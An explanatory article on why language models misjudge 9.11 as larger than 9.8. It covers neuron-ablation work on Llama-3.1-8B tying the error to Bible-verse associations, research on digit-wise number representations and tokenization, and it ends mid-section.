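# Irrelevant learned associations in language models' number comparison and arithmetic

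## The 9.11 and 9.8 error, and how researchers look for its cause

When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, many large language models have wrongly answered 9.11. The mistake drew wide attention in July 2024, when the same models could already write working programs and pass demanding exams. It has since become a favorite test case in interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a model to explain its answers. The error is easy to reproduce, and anyone can check the right answer by hand.

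### How the error became known

The question reached the public through a Chinese television singing contest. In an episode of *Singer* that aired on July 13, 2024, the pop star Sun Nan took third place with 13.8% of the studio audience's vote, just ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore with 13.11%. Some viewers protested that Moore had the higher share. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, 8% of the 5,191 people who answered one online poll agreed with them. Other viewers asked chatbots, and the Chinese news outlet Yicai then asked 12 chatbots whether 9.9 or 9.11 is higher. Eight chose 9.11, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The four that answered correctly were Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's Ernie, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao.

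The chatbots that answered correctly did so in different ways. TechNode reported that Baidu's compared the fractional parts, while Tencent's subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative number. *Maths test stumps AI models* (Chen, 2024), a South China Morning Post article, reports that Alibaba's model ran a short computer program. Its correct answer is therefore little evidence of how the language model itself compares decimals. The article also reports that Doubao answered correctly, explaining that $9.90 is clearly more money than $9.11. The article's headline writes the number as 9.90. If Chen typed it that way, the extra zero may account for the different result, since Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT also did better with 13.80 than with 13.8.

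Chatbots outside China made the same mistake. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got the wrong answer from GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Advanced and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models failed unless Goodside put the two numbers before the question or changed the wording, according to IT Services Circle's *Why Large Language Models Mistake 9.11 > 9.9*. Answers also varied over time. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reported on August 20 that GPT-4o now had it right, and the next person to try got 9.11 again. These reports are mostly anecdotal. None gives an error rate over many attempts, even though chatbots' answers are partly random and companies update the models without notice. Still, they show that the mistake was common and that it came and went with small changes in the question.

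### Why 9.8 is larger, and where 9.11 comes later

9.8 is larger than 9.11 by 0.69, because 9.8 equals 9.80 and 80 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths. A reader who treats the digits after the point as a whole number compares 11 with 8 and wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger. Within days of the contest, Zhang (2024) reported in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* that specialist websites had suggested the chatbots were making this mistake.

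Placing 9.11 after 9.9 is wrong for decimals but correct for many other things written with a point. 16x Eval, a vendor of software for testing models, gives version numbers, chapter and verse, and the numbering of documents and standards as examples. Calendar dates are another. In all of these, 9.11 also comes after 9.8, the number that much of the later research uses.

| What the numerals stand for | 9.8 | 9.11 | Higher or later |
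|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal numbers | 9 and 80 hundredths | 9 and 11 hundredths | 9.8 |
| Bible chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 8 | chapter 9, verse 11 | 9.11 |
| Date, month first | September 8 | September 11 | 9.11 |
| Date, day first | August 9 | November 9 | 9.11 |
| Software version | version 9, update 8 | version 9, update 11 | 9.11 |
| Section of a document | chapter 9, section 8 | chapter 9, section 11 | 9.11 |
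| Digits after the point as a whole number | 8 | 11 | 9.11 |

Every row except the decimal one ends in 9.11. The model would give this answer if something in it treated the numerals as Bible verses, or if it treated them as decimals but compared 11 with 8, so the wrong answer alone cannot reveal its cause. Testing other numbers helps only a little. For example, 9.57 cannot be a date because no month has 57 days, but Luke 9:57 is a real verse, and a model that compares 57 with 8 would still choose 9.57. TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves once users added that they meant numerical value, but this does not settle the cause either, because such a hint could correct any of the wrong readings.

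A model's written reasoning may not reveal the cause of its error, because the model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they need not match the computation that produced its answer. Some explanations fit the whole-number reading, in which the digits after the decimal point are compared as whole numbers. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to use search engines and code, prints an answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. After observing that both numbers begin with 9, the answer reads: "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." Other explanations make no sense under any reading. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, a software vendor's poll of AI models on 9.11 and 9.9, Claude 3 Haiku gave 9.11 as the larger number by 0.21. GLM 4.7 Flash rewrote the numbers correctly as 9.110 and 9.900, then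 described both as having a 1 in the tenths place.

Writing out the steps can still lead a model to the correct answer. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model that reasons in writing before it answers, compares 8.11 with 8.9. The model rewrites 0.9 as 0.90 and orders the numbers correctly.

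### Which models still make the error

By late 2026 the leading models answer the plain question correctly. Opper's poll is undated, but it includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which places it in 2026. Of 48 votes, 41 were for 9.9. The seven wrong votes came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and GLM 4.7 Flash, nearly all of them old or small. The pattern is clear, but one vote per model is weak evidence, and Mistral Small appears twice, with one vote each way.

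The best evidence on the newest models covers more than this one pair of numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on elementary questions. The researchers wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one model from earlier in the year had failed at least once. Even so, the 18 models averaged 98% on the original questions in the mathematical and algorithmic group, which includes comparing magnitudes and sorting.

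Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by counting how often a model got all 16 attempts right on a set of four closely related questions. In the same mathematical group, that figure ranged from 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 30.0% for GPT-6 Luna, one of the small, fast models. It also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when the researchers turned its reasoning effort from high to low. The effect of reasoning is relevant here because the experiments on the 9.11 error mostly concern models that answer immediately.

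*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, still lists comparing 9.11 with 9.9 among the failures of state-of-the-art models. Its own decimal experiments are a harder test, measuring the number length at which accuracy drops below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above that threshold for much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. For strong models, the difficulty therefore seems to have moved from short decimals to long ones.

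Research into the cause of the error focuses on weaker models because researchers need a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, to look inside it, and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs private. Most internal studies use small models with public weights, especially Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024. It has about 8 billion weights, runs on a single graphics card and still makes the error. Sandoval (2025) based *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* on its answers to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same experiments on the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so we can only guess whether it failed for the same reason.

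### What happens to the question inside a model

Before Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes a prompt, software cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces that the model reads or writes as single units. The decimal 9.11 typically becomes "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 becomes "9", "." and "8". Ni attributes the error to this split, because it leaves 11 and 8 as separate pieces that look like whole numbers. The split probably contributes, but it cannot be the full cause, because the model answers some wordings of the question correctly even though the numbers are split the same way.

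For each token position the model keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers, the *residual stream*. The model has 32 *layers*, which work one after another, and each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. A layer has two parts, one for attention and one called an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The final state of the stream at a position is therefore a sum:

x_final = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_32 + m_32)

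Here x_0 is the token itself, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts. Because these terms add up to the result, researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

*Attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each layer. The model begins its answer at the last position of the prompt, so attention heads must bring information about 8 and 11 there. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes such a transfer in a Qwen model that compares three numbers correctly. At each number, that model adds its representations of all the numbers so far and computes a yes-or-no flag for whether the current one is the largest yet.

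The MLP part handles each position separately. Its units are *neurons*, and each neuron has an activation on each token, a single number that may be high on one kind of text and near zero on most others. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, about 459,000 in all, which is far too many for people to inspect individually. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce therefore trained a language model to write a description of every neuron, as reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Researchers who speak of a "Bible verse neuron" are using this sort of description, which summarizes the text on which the neuron is active but does not explain how the neuron affects a comparison of decimals.

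Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study *features* instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that they interpret as representing one concept; it may be a single neuron or a direction across many. They find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The SAEs in Sandoval's study have 32,768 features, with 50 active on each token. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, labels one from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B "references to biblical texts and verses". The language model GPT-4o mini also wrote this label.

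After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, a score that it then converts into a probability. If the model replies with just the number, both candidate answers start with "9" and ".", and the decision falls on the next token, where "8" competes with "11". The quantity to watch is the difference

Δ = logit("11") − logit("8")

When Δ is above zero, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. Researchers can also apply the same conversion to the stream at earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, to see roughly where in the 32 layers one answer starts to score higher than the other.

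### Tools for testing a suspected cause

*Attribution* estimates how much a component contributed to the model's preference for a given output token. A common method multiplies a neuron's activation, a, by ∂Δ/∂a, the rate at which Δ changes with that activation. The product, a × ∂Δ/∂a, approximates how far Δ would fall if the activation were set to zero. Researchers can compute it for all 459,000 neurons at once and rank them as possible causes of the error, but the ranking can be badly wrong where the model's response is far from linear.

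*Ablation* tests a suspected component directly. The researcher switches it off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and runs the prompt again. If the answer changes from 9.11 to 9.8, the component contributed to the error, regardless of how it was labeled. *Steering* is more general. The researcher raises or lowers activations during a run to change the output. To test whether an association with Bible verses causes the error, a researcher could strengthen a Bible feature on a prompt the model normally gets right and see whether the wrong answer appears.

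In *patching*, a researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. Sandoval used two layouts of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, and copied the activity of particular layers or attention heads from the correct run into the incorrect one. If the answer becomes correct, the copied activity contained something that the incorrect run lacked. Researchers can also copy activity from the incorrect run into the correct one to see whether it causes the error.

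A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a quantity from the model's internal activity, such as which of two numbers is larger, without changing the model's run. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes on several small open models that had to compare numbers in different notations. As the numbers grew larger or longer, the models' stated answers generally got worse, while the probes' accuracy stayed much higher. A successful probe shows that the internal activity contains the information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

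With tools like these, researchers have arrived at three explanations of the 9.11 error. The *association explanation* is that concepts such as Bible verses and dates lead the model to order the numbers incorrectly. It grew out of an experiment that switched off neurons linked to those concepts. The *digit explanation* is that the model handles numbers as strings of digits instead of as values. The *format explanation* is that the wording and layout of the prompt make the model fail at a comparison it can otherwise make. More than one explanation could be true of the same model, since a prompt's layout might trigger the association with verses or dates.

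## The case that Bible verses and dates cause the error

The association explanation comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its web interface, Monitor, let anyone put a question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, see which neurons were active on each token, and strengthen or suppress them. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the tool in *Monitor* and used it to investigate why the model says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. They concluded that neurons associated with Bible verses were pushing the model towards the wrong answer. To test this, they switched the neurons off and measured the model's accuracy on 1,280 similar questions.

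### A description for every neuron

The investigation depended on the database of neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had built for the same model. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two terms:

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, w₁ and w₂ are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. The second term, and therefore the activation, can be positive or negative, and the two signs may correspond to different kinds of text. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast". Choi and colleagues therefore described every neuron twice, once for each sign.

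To describe a neuron, they searched a collection of chatbot conversations and web pages for the excerpts on which it was most active. A language model was given 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed a description. It did this 25 times. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activations on a new set of excerpts: 20 on which it was very active and five random ones. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the database keeps the best of the 25.

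This scoring can rule out a description that merely sounds sensible. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one about word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds mainly to spelling.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could revise each description after seeing its score. The simulator was trained on descriptions like the automatic ones, which may have raised their scores, but a model without that training also gave them slightly higher scores, at 0.38 against 0.34. The labels are therefore about as good as a careful person's, and much cheaper. The expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for the whole model, while the automatic method cost less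 than five cents per neuron. Still, the labels mainly describe the text on which a neuron is most active, and a neuron can also affect an answer at lower activations.

### Active neurons and influential neurons

Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. *Discover What Every Neuron in the Llama Model Does* (Hagag, 2024) reproduces Transluce's definitions of both. Some neurons normally have much larger activations than others, so Monitor divides each activation by a value that the neuron exceeds only about once in 100,000 cases. A high score therefore means that the neuron is unusually active compared with its usual level.

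Attribution also takes the model's output into account. The user selects a token in the answer, and for each neuron the tool computes

attribution = a × ∂ log p(t) / ∂a

where a is the neuron's activation, without the division, and p(t) is the probability of the selected token. Hagag gives the formula with the probability itself in place of its logarithm. This changes the size of the values but not the ranking, because the two versions differ by a factor of p(t), which is the same for every neuron. If "11" and "8" are the only likely tokens at that point, the ranking for "11" also matches one based on Δ, the difference between their logits. In that case ∂ log p("11") / ∂a equals p("8") × ∂Δ/∂a, and p("8") is again the same for every neuron.

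The two rankings can be very different. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.9, and each unit of activation raises the log-probability of "11" by 0.01. Its attribution is 0.009. Another neuron has an activation of only 0.2 but raises the log-probability by 0.5 per unit, so its attribution is 0.1, about eleven times that of the first neuron.

Meng and colleagues found such a difference on the question about 9.8 and 9.11. When they ranked neurons by activation, the tool showed neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with gravity. Both make sense, because 9.11 looks like 9/11 and falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared. When they ranked neurons by attribution, the tool instead showed neurons associated with Bible verses.

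The gravity neurons show why activation alone is weak evidence that a neuron contributed to the error. Nothing about gravity would lead a model to rank 9.11 above 9.8, so these neurons were probably active because 9.8 often appears in texts about physics. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, found a similar pattern when they used Transluce's tools to examine the same model on 54 moral questions. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the setting of the question. For example, when versions of the trolley problem changed how a person could divert the trolley, some of the top descriptions concerned the mechanism for diverting it. Dasdan and colleagues caution that a high rank does not show that a neuron influenced the model's verdict.

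The September 11 neurons are a more plausible cause, because reading the numerals as dates does lead to the wrong answer. But a neuron that responds to texts about the attacks may have nothing to do with the order of days in a month. Attribution is more informative than the texts a neuron responds to, because it measures the neuron's link to the answer, but the researchers still had to switch the neurons off to find out whether they mattered.

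### Switching off neurons by topic

A list of hundreds of active neurons is difficult to read, so Monitor groups them with what Transluce calls an AI linter, named after programs that flag suspicious code. According to Dasdan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini first shortens each neuron's description. Another model then converts the short descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A clustering algorithm groups the descriptions whose embeddings are close together. Finally, GPT-4o mini writes a title for each group and rates how closely its descriptions are related. The title is based on the shortened descriptions, and the system does not check it against the neurons' activity.

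Sandoval recounts that the main suspected causes of the error on the decimal question were the groups of neurons for the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. To test each topic, Meng and colleagues wrote a phrase for it, found the 500 neurons whose descriptions matched the phrase best, and set their activations to zero. They chose the neurons by these descriptions rather than by trying many combinations and keeping whichever one produced the right answer.

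Zeroing a neuron has a simple direct effect. The output of an MLP is a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed list of numbers:

m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

If a₁ becomes zero, the first term disappears and the others in that layer don't change. Later layers then receive a slightly different residual stream and may respond differently, so the total effect can be larger or smaller than the attributions suggest. The 500 neurons are about 0.1% of the model's total. A set of that size can have an effect that no single neuron has, which may be one reason Sandoval had no success steering eight individually selected neurons.

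Other people soon used Monitor on other mistakes. In a comment on the Transluce founders' letter introducing the lab, one reader described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The reader found groups of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is an anecdote about a single question, and the reader does not mention suppressing unrelated neurons for comparison. Still, as in the decimal case, a short string has a common meaning that is irrelevant to the question.

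Hagag's experience is a reason to be careful with such reports. He asked the model how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and two sisters. The right answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Neither suppressing neurons related to diversity nor strengthening neurons related to gender roles produced the right answer. Hagag then suppressed a group labeled "chemical compounds and reactions", which has no obvious connection to the question, and the model answered correctly, though with reasoning that he found strange. With enough attempts, some change to the model will probably correct a wrong answer, even if the suppressed concept did not cause the mistake.

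### The test on 1,280 questions

Meng and colleagues guarded against this problem by testing many questions and by switching off random neurons for comparison. Each question asked the model to compare two decimals with the same whole number, X.Y and X.Z, such as 9.8 and 9.11. X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13, which gives 320 pairs. The researchers put each pair into two question templates, in both orders, for a total of 1,280 questions.

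X.Y is the larger number in every pair. A model that always read the numerals as chapter and verse would choose X.Z every time and score 0%. A model that guessed at random would average 50%, and one that always chose the first number would score exactly 50%, because each pair appears in both orders. The test is therefore good at detecting the wrong ordering. A higher score is limited evidence that a model compares decimals correctly, because the right answer always has fewer digits and a model could find it by choosing the shorter number.

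| Neurons switched off | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,280 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 |
| Random neurons | 54% to 57% | 691 to 730 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 |
| Suspected associations combined | 79% in the table, 77% in the text | 1,011 or 986 |

The unmodified model did only a little better than guessing. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised its accuracy by 21 percentage points, or about 270 more correct answers. On a test of this size, chance alone would typically change accuracy by no more than about three points. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference, so the improvement depends on which neurons are switched off.

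The error rate fell from 45% to 24%, so nearly half of the errors disappeared. Sandoval later summarized this as a 21% reduction, which understates it because 21 is the drop in percentage points. More than half of the errors remained, so the Bible-verse neurons that the researchers found cannot be the whole explanation.

Meng and colleagues give two figures for the combined set, 0.79 in their table and 77% in their text, and do not explain the difference. Either way, the combined set does only one to three points better than the Bible-verse neurons alone. One possible reason is that the groups overlap, since a neuron that responds to many kinds of numbered lists could match several phrases. Another is that the Bible-verse neurons are the most important group. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but other researchers can investigate them because Transluce released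 its code about a week after the launch (*observatory*, 2024).

Switching off the neurons associated with software versions, which follow the same order as Bible verses, also helped, but less. Neurons associated with climbing were active on the question too, but turned out not to matter. Without the experiment, an observer could have blamed climbing as easily as the Bible, because American rock climbers grade the difficulty of routes on a scale that runs 5.8, 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, which also puts 5.11 above 5.8.

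### How a Bible verse could reverse the order

The proposed mechanism starts with the resemblance between 9.8 and 9:8, the usual way of writing chapter 9, verse 8. Some publishers print a point instead of the colon. When the model processes the numerals in the question, neurons that respond to biblical references activate and add to the residual stream. Later layers then treat 8 and 11 as verse numbers. Because verse 11 comes after verse 8, the model treats 11 as bigger, and the logit for "11" ends up higher than the logit for "8". The mechanism would be the same if the model treated the numerals as dates.

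Meng and colleagues tested the beginning and the end of this chain. Neurons with biblical labels had high attribution, and switching them off changed many answers. The study did not observe the middle step, where the model would have to represent the numbers as verses and put them in order. The neurons could influence the answer in some other way, for example by making the model more likely to treat the digits after a point as a whole number, whatever the text is about.

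Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people often quote and cite the Bible. The Bible has about 31,000 numbered verses, and any passage that prints them in order shows 11 after 8. Meng and colleagues searched the neuron database for traces of this text and found that about 0.4% of the descriptions matched biblical terms. That is at least 1,800 neurons, several times the 500 they switched off. This evidence is indirect because it counts neuron descriptions, not texts in the training data. Still, it suggests that a noticeable part of the model's capacity goes to biblical text, which may help explain why Bible verses mattered more than software versions. Some of the remaining errors could also come from Bible-related neurons that stayed on.

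The researchers also found that accuracy depended on the distance between the two numbers. This could be because some decimals are easier for the model to compare, or because some verses are easier for it to put in order. The test questions make these explanations hard to separate, because numbers that are further apart as decimals tend to be closer together as verses. 9.9 and 9.10 are 0.80 apart as decimals, the largest gap in the test, but they are consecutive verses. 9.6 and 9.13 are only 0.47 apart as decimals, the smallest gap, but they are seven verses apart.

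When Z had only one digit, as in a comparison of 9.8 with 9.3, the model was right 100% of the time, so it can interpret the question and compare simple decimals. The association explanation fits this result well, because verse 8 comes after verse 3 and a biblical reading would therefore give the right answer. But a model with no biblical associations would also get these questions right if it compared 8 with 3 as whole numbers, and it would fail when comparing 9.8 with 9.11.

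## The case that models compare digits instead of values

Comparing digits could lead a model to say 9.11 is larger than 9.8 even without any association with Bible verses or dates. If the model stores the two numbers in pieces and compares them one pair at a time, the 9s and the decimal points match, and 11 is greater than 8, so it picks 9.11. The error would then come from how models represent numbers in general, and any resemblance to Bible verse numbering would be incidental.

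The view dates from 2024, and its original evidence concerns whole numbers. Levy and Geva (2024) argued in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit of a number separately, and that this explains their mistakes in simple addition and comparison.

### Errors that fall in a single digit

The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. A system that added values with a little noise would answer something like 831 or 834. According to Levy and Geva, language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are much further off in value but have only one wrong digit.

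Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in Transluce's experiment, was tested on 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, with sums below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o rarely failed on such short additions, but its errors on longer ones showed the same pattern.

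The second test is closer to the 9.11 question. Levy and Geva took pairs of numbers between 0 and 999 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and asked the model which was larger.

| Digit that differs | Gap between the numbers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 to 9 | 4,232 | 259 | 94% |
| Tens | 10 to 90 | 4,351 | 140 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 100 to 900 | 4,054 | 356 | 92% |

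If the model compared noisy values, it should do much better on 121 and 921 than on 121 and 129, but it did slightly worse when the hundreds digit differed. This is good evidence against a simple comparison of values, at least for this model and this wording. Closeness does matter in other settings. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that models struggle when two numbers in different notations are within about 7% of each other. It also found that probes can often read the right ranking when the model states the wrong one.

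### How a circular probe reads a digit

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model, using a probe that places each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each step from one digit to the next is 36 degrees, and 9 is next to 0. The probe learns to turn the residual stream at the number's last token into the two coordinates of a digit d:

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

In the number 375, the tens digit is 7, which belongs at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, or roughly the point (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe for tens returns (−0.35, −0.90), that point lies at about 249 degrees. Dividing by 36 gives 6.9, so the nearest digit is 7. Separate probes for the hundreds and units should return points near 108 and 180 degrees, which stand for 3 and 5. Together, the three digits give 375.

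The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases mostly scored below 20%. Base 5 probes did better, perhaps because a number's last base-10 digit determines its last base-5 digit.

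The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral reads every digit as a separate token, but Llama has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The token for 375 doesn't show the digits 3, 7 and 5, so Llama must have learned them from how people use numbers in text. The probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, with a peak accuracy of 69% on "zero" to "fifty".

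A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the model does not store the value accurately enough for arithmetic. The result is weaker evidence about comparison, because neighboring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. If the probe were off by one degree, its answer would be wrong but still close enough to distinguish 375 from 600.

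To test whether the model uses the digits, the researchers changed them during a run. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of one digit's two coordinates in layer 3. This moves the digit halfway around the circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. The 7 becomes a 2, so the model should answer 325 if it uses the digits.

Changing the model's representation of a digit produced exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were at least close, for example with the intended digit changed to a value one too high or too low. A comparable change to a value representation succeeded less than 1% of the time, and replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, but the method usually failed to produce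 the intended change, even though the researchers made the reversed signal 19 times stronger. They acknowledge that the model may have other representations of the same number. They tested no decimals, though they expected the result to extend to fractions.

### Later evidence for both digits and values

Later studies support the idea that models represent digits, but also show that they represent size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, which is the number of digits to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are only one edit apart.

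Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. Because every number in this range is a single token in these models, differences in how numbers are split into tokens cannot explain the result. The share explained by edit distance fell to about 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and rose to 31% when it marked them as strings of text. Context can therefore change how much the digits matter, but marking the numbers as integers does not remove the digits' influence.

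Marjieh and colleagues also built a practical task in which a model had to choose the chemical concentration closest to a target. If the target is 331, 357 is closer in value than 231, but 231 shares all but one digit with the target. They found that this preference for similar strings can lead models to choose the wrong concentration.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) replies to Levy and Geva more directly. It measures how far apart models place different numbers in their internal activity. The logarithm of the number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. This is a strong reason to doubt that models treat numbers only as strings. But the number of digits is a crude measure that doesn't distinguish 121 from 979, so the result does not show that individual digits are unimportant.

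The number of digits may matter more for the 9.11 question than that average suggests. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that six models represent numbers on opposite sides of 10 as further apart than their sizes would predict. The same happens at 100, but not at 15, where the number of digits stays the same. In every pair in Transluce's test, the wrong answer ended in a two-digit piece and the right one in a single digit, so the endings fell on opposite sides of 10. Cacioli did not test decimals. A similar gap there could make a two-digit ending stand out, but it would not by itself reverse an answer.

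A model can also represent the right digits without computing with them correctly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment on a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. Probes could detect the last digit of each number being added, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum.

### What tokenization can explain

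The best-known version of the digit explanation attributes the error to tokenization, which makes the 8 and the 11 after the decimal points separate tokens. To compare the decimals correctly, the model has to learn that the 8 means eight tenths and the 11 means eleven hundredths.

Comparing digits gives the right answer if the model lines them up from the decimal point, because it then compares the 8 of 9.8 with the first 1 of 9.11 and chooses 9.8. The model wrongly chooses 9.11 when it lines up the ends of the numbers, as one does with whole numbers, and in effect compares 08 with 11. A model that stored the values eight and eleven with no digits would make the same mistake, so the error is not itself evidence that models store digits instead of values. On this view, it suggests that the model fails to combine the pieces of a decimal into a single value.

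Models split numbers into tokens differently, which allows a partial test of the argument. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that early Llama models and the Qwen family use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which according to Cacioli splits two-digit numbers into two tokens, also compared 11 with 8 in its written answer. Apparently a model can make this mistake without a single token for "11", by combining the separate digits into eleven.

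Tokenization still affects arithmetic in general. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which models with one token per digit consistently did better. But researchers can't easily test this by changing how a finished model splits numbers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried such changes in *Number Cookbook* while training existing models further, and none worked as well as the original design.

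The tokens alone also cannot explain the answer, because Sandoval's model answered differently in two prompt layouts that contained the same numbers. Something later in the model must determine whether it makes the mistake.

Some wrong answers do not look like whole-number comparisons. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9 "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place". The digits in this explanation are lined up correctly, but the conclusion is wrong. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model described the procedure correctly and used it to conclude that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. Written explanations are unreliable evidence about a model's computation, but this one does not suggest that the model just compared 11 with 9.

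Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of decimal comparison. Their benchmark covers 17 tasks, including choosing the larger or smaller of two integers, decimals, fractions or numbers in scientific notation. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 questions for each task and number length, and told the models to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 were highly accurate at choosing the larger of two integers, except when the integers were very long.

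Accuracy generally fell as numbers grew longer, but a wrong answer does not always mean that the model chose the wrong number. The models had to write out their answer in full, so one that picked the right decimal but copied it incompletely would score zero for an exact match. On the longest decimals, with 61 to 100 digits, answers were typically 30 to 60 digits too long or too short, while about 60% of the digits matched. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty there was producing a number of the right length. The average accuracy scores also do not separate pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, in which the smaller number has more digits after the point, from easier pairs.

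### Comparing numbers and units separately

To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model could convert both lengths to meters and compare 1.10 with 1.2. Or it could use two separate cues, the larger number in 110 cm and the larger unit in 1.2 m. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that the use of separate cues describes models better.

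They measured the difference between two quantities on a logarithmic scale. For this example, with meters as the base unit, it is

log₁₀(110) − log₁₀(1.2) + log₁₀(0.01) − log₁₀(1) ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

The minus sign means the second length is greater, and the result's small magnitude means the lengths are close. In this case the two cues nearly cancel out.

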